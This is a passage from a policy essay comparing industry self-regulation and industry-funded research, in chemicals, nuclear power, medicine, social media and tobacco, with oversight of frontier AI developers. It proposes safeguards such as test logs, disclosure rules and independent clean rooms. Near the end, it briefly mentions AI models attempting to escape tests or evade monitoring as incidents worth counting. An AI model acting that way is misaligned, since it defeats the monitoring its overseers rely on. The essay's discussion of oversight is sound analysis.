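Researchers could measure the pollution because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic releases in a standard form, whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. AI has no comparable figures. Each developer largely chooses which tests to run and how to report them, so an AI version of the program could fail just as badly without anyone being able to show it.

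The nuclear industry's programme worked much better. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the utilities' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

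Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every utility knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the country against nuclear power, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can order a plant to close, also backed INPO.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the NRC mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives left.

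American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, partly because they had fewer breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. INPO deserves only some of the credit, since the NRC had also tightened its rules and changes in the electricity market gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor, damage that INPO and the NRC had both missed.

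AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another utility run its reactor safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and sharing safety knowledge can reveal how a model works. Developers also have less to fear from each other's accidents, because an incident at one has not so far closed the others. The fines under California's SB 53 are a weak substitute for a regulator's power to shut a plant.

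### Whether readers discount industry research

Company money would do less harm if readers allowed for the funder's interests. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether physicians do this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent summaries of invented drug trials of high, medium or low quality to 503 American internists, and 269 responded. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or named no funder.

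The physicians were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they were less willing to prescribe one after an industry-funded trial, and the drop was about the same whether the trial was good or poor. The odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. For example, if 50% would have prescribed it after an NIH trial, only about 34% would have after an otherwise identical industry trial.

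Disclosure changed how these readers judged the evidence, but it hurts the credibility of companies that fund excellent studies as well as those that fund bad ones. It may also reduce trust in research generally. According to Kimin Eom of the ANU College of Business and Economics, a US study found that learning about scientists' financial motives reduced people's trust in science.

Readers of AI policy reports might react less strongly than the physicians did. Physicians learn to evaluate trials, and they have seen several decades of drug-company scandals. They also saw the funder's name, whereas joint reports usually list authors' employers but not their institutes' funders. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment by giving legislative staff the same AI safety paper and naming a different funder in each copy.

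Physicians had good reason to be wary of company-sponsored studies. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

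The usual checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials were, if anything, better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. More likely explanations are that companies test a drug against a weak alternative or don't publish disappointing trials, and a careful reader of any one paper would usually miss both.

These numbers are hard to apply to joint reports, because nobody can observe what a report would have advised without its company authors. They apply better to a developer's safety tests of its own model. Outsiders could repeat such tests on a released model and see whether the developer's results are consistently more flattering than their own. But outsiders couldn't do this for a model that the developer uses only internally, or find tests that it never mentioned.

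### What happened in social media research

Social media research resembles AI research more closely, because the companies hold most of the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected examples of how those companies influence the research. They chose the examples to support a case for reform, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

Their most useful example is a study in which Meta and a group of academics examined how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Two academics with existing ties to Meta chose the rest of the academic team, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

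The researchers published their plans in advance, which should have made it harder to hide unwelcome results, but Meta still changed what they were studying. During the project it took 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. Meta did not disclose the measures when the papers came out, so the reviewers and editors couldn't take them into account.

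An embedded evaluator could have the same problem. Apollo Research's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and staff might be unusually careful while the team is there. Visits without a fixed end date, or access to records from before the evaluators arrived, would make the problem less likely.

The same research shows how much a company can gain from choosing its own statistical standards. In one experiment, researchers paid people to stay off Meta's platforms before the election and found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.015. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, it rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so they treated the result as not significant.

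The correction was reasonable, since a study that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance. But in earlier research on how its platform benefited well-being, Meta had used a significance threshold of 0.1. A company that can choose the standard for each study can require stronger evidence of harms than of benefits.

Outsiders also had trouble getting reliable data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, Facebook promised to support independent academics. Some waited almost two years for data, then published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing from it. There is no sign that Facebook left them out deliberately, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

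Many academics funded by Meta may not have disclosed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. A funded student might publish nothing relevant, and the database the team searched may miss some acknowledgements. Still, active researchers usually publish more than one paper, so the number of acknowledgements seems low.

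### How closely these industries resemble AI

| Case | What outsiders can measure | Who stands behind the promise | Number of companies | Research without company access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Patients' health | Regulators that can refuse a drug | Hundreds | Possible once a drug is on sale, but expensive |
| Responsible Care | Toxic releases and accidents | Nobody enforced the codes, though environmental laws still applied | More than 100 | Possible, using figures the law requires |
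| INPO | Shutdowns and equipment failures | The NRC, which can close a plant | Several dozen at the start | Partly possible, using NRC records |
| Social media | Public posts, but rarely what each user saw | Few US rules, and newer EU rules on data access | A few large platforms | Difficult, and harder since platforms restricted access |
| Frontier AI | Behaviour of released models, but not the chance of a catastrophe | California and the EU, with New York from 2027 | A few leading developers | Possible for released models, but not for training or internal use |

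Anyone can question a released AI model and publish the answers, which is one clear advantage AI has over social media. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, and outsiders learned of them only when a company or a victim disclosed them.

The AI industry is easier to inspect but harder to study because it has few companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had thousands of plants to compare, so they could detect an average change of 16%. With half a dozen developers, researchers could miss a much larger effect. They would have to study individual decisions closely instead, as METR did at Anthropic.

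The worst risks are also hard to measure. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial, and chemical companies can weigh their waste, but an AI developer that goes five years without a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky. Meltdowns are rare too, so the nuclear industry tracked smaller failures such as unplanned shutdowns. AI companies could track attempts by models to escape from tests or evade monitoring. Those counts would help only if every company used the same definitions and looked equally hard, because a company with no monitoring would report no incidents.

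### The case for working with companies

Companies often learn about a danger before anyone else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and that Exxon made accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s. Outsiders who refuse all contact with an industry have to wait for leaks, lawsuits or their own slower research. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want academics and industry to separate completely, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps their findings reach products and policies.

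The same examples also support the opposite view, because the asbestos companies and Exxon kept their findings private. Access is useful to the public only if the people who get it can report what they learn.

AI also differs from tobacco, the industry critics most often compare it with. Tobacco executives spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer, but AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that some leading figures at AI companies emphasise the risks of their own technology, though it doubts that their motives are always altruistic. A joint report that warns of catastrophe therefore can't be the same kind of deception, but its authors might still exaggerate distant dangers or steer readers towards remedies that suit their employers.

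### Safeguards from other fields

**Registration.** Medical researchers have to record a trial in a public register before it starts, so that others can see if the results never appear. AI developers could do the same with safety tests. But a drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, while a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon, so it could run a test privately and register it only if it liked the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this problem about Meta's research. An automatic log of every test, open to an outside evaluator, would work better than a register that the company fills in itself.

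Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors and reviewers several times about their ties to industry, and to treat a failure to answer honestly as misconduct that could lead to retraction. These ties would include past funding and special access to data as well as shares and salaries. Joint reports could easily follow the same rule. The disclosures should include free computing power, since an institute can depend on it as much as on a grant.

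If several companies pay into one fund, researchers depend less on any one of them. But pooling alone doesn't make research independent of the industry, as the tobacco companies showed. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the tobacco industry's joint research council had distinguished scientific advisers, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 court case, the industry gave the jury a list of the universities it had supported.

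The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better model. Since 1980 it has received roughly half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from engine and vehicle makers, and neither chooses its studies. The AI Safety Fund could also bar its funders from choosing studies, and it would not need to raise more money to do so.

A contract can forbid a company from blocking a paper. Facebook promised the academics it supported after Cambridge Analytica that it would have no advance control over what they published. But the data it gave them was late and incomplete, so researchers also need a way to check what a company provides. They need protection from later demands too. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

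Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest "clean rooms", secure places where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking copies away, like those the US census already provides. Independent boards, not the companies, would decide who gets in. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer something similar, but they choose the evaluators themselves. An independent board could take over that decision without requiring the companies to reveal anything more to the public.
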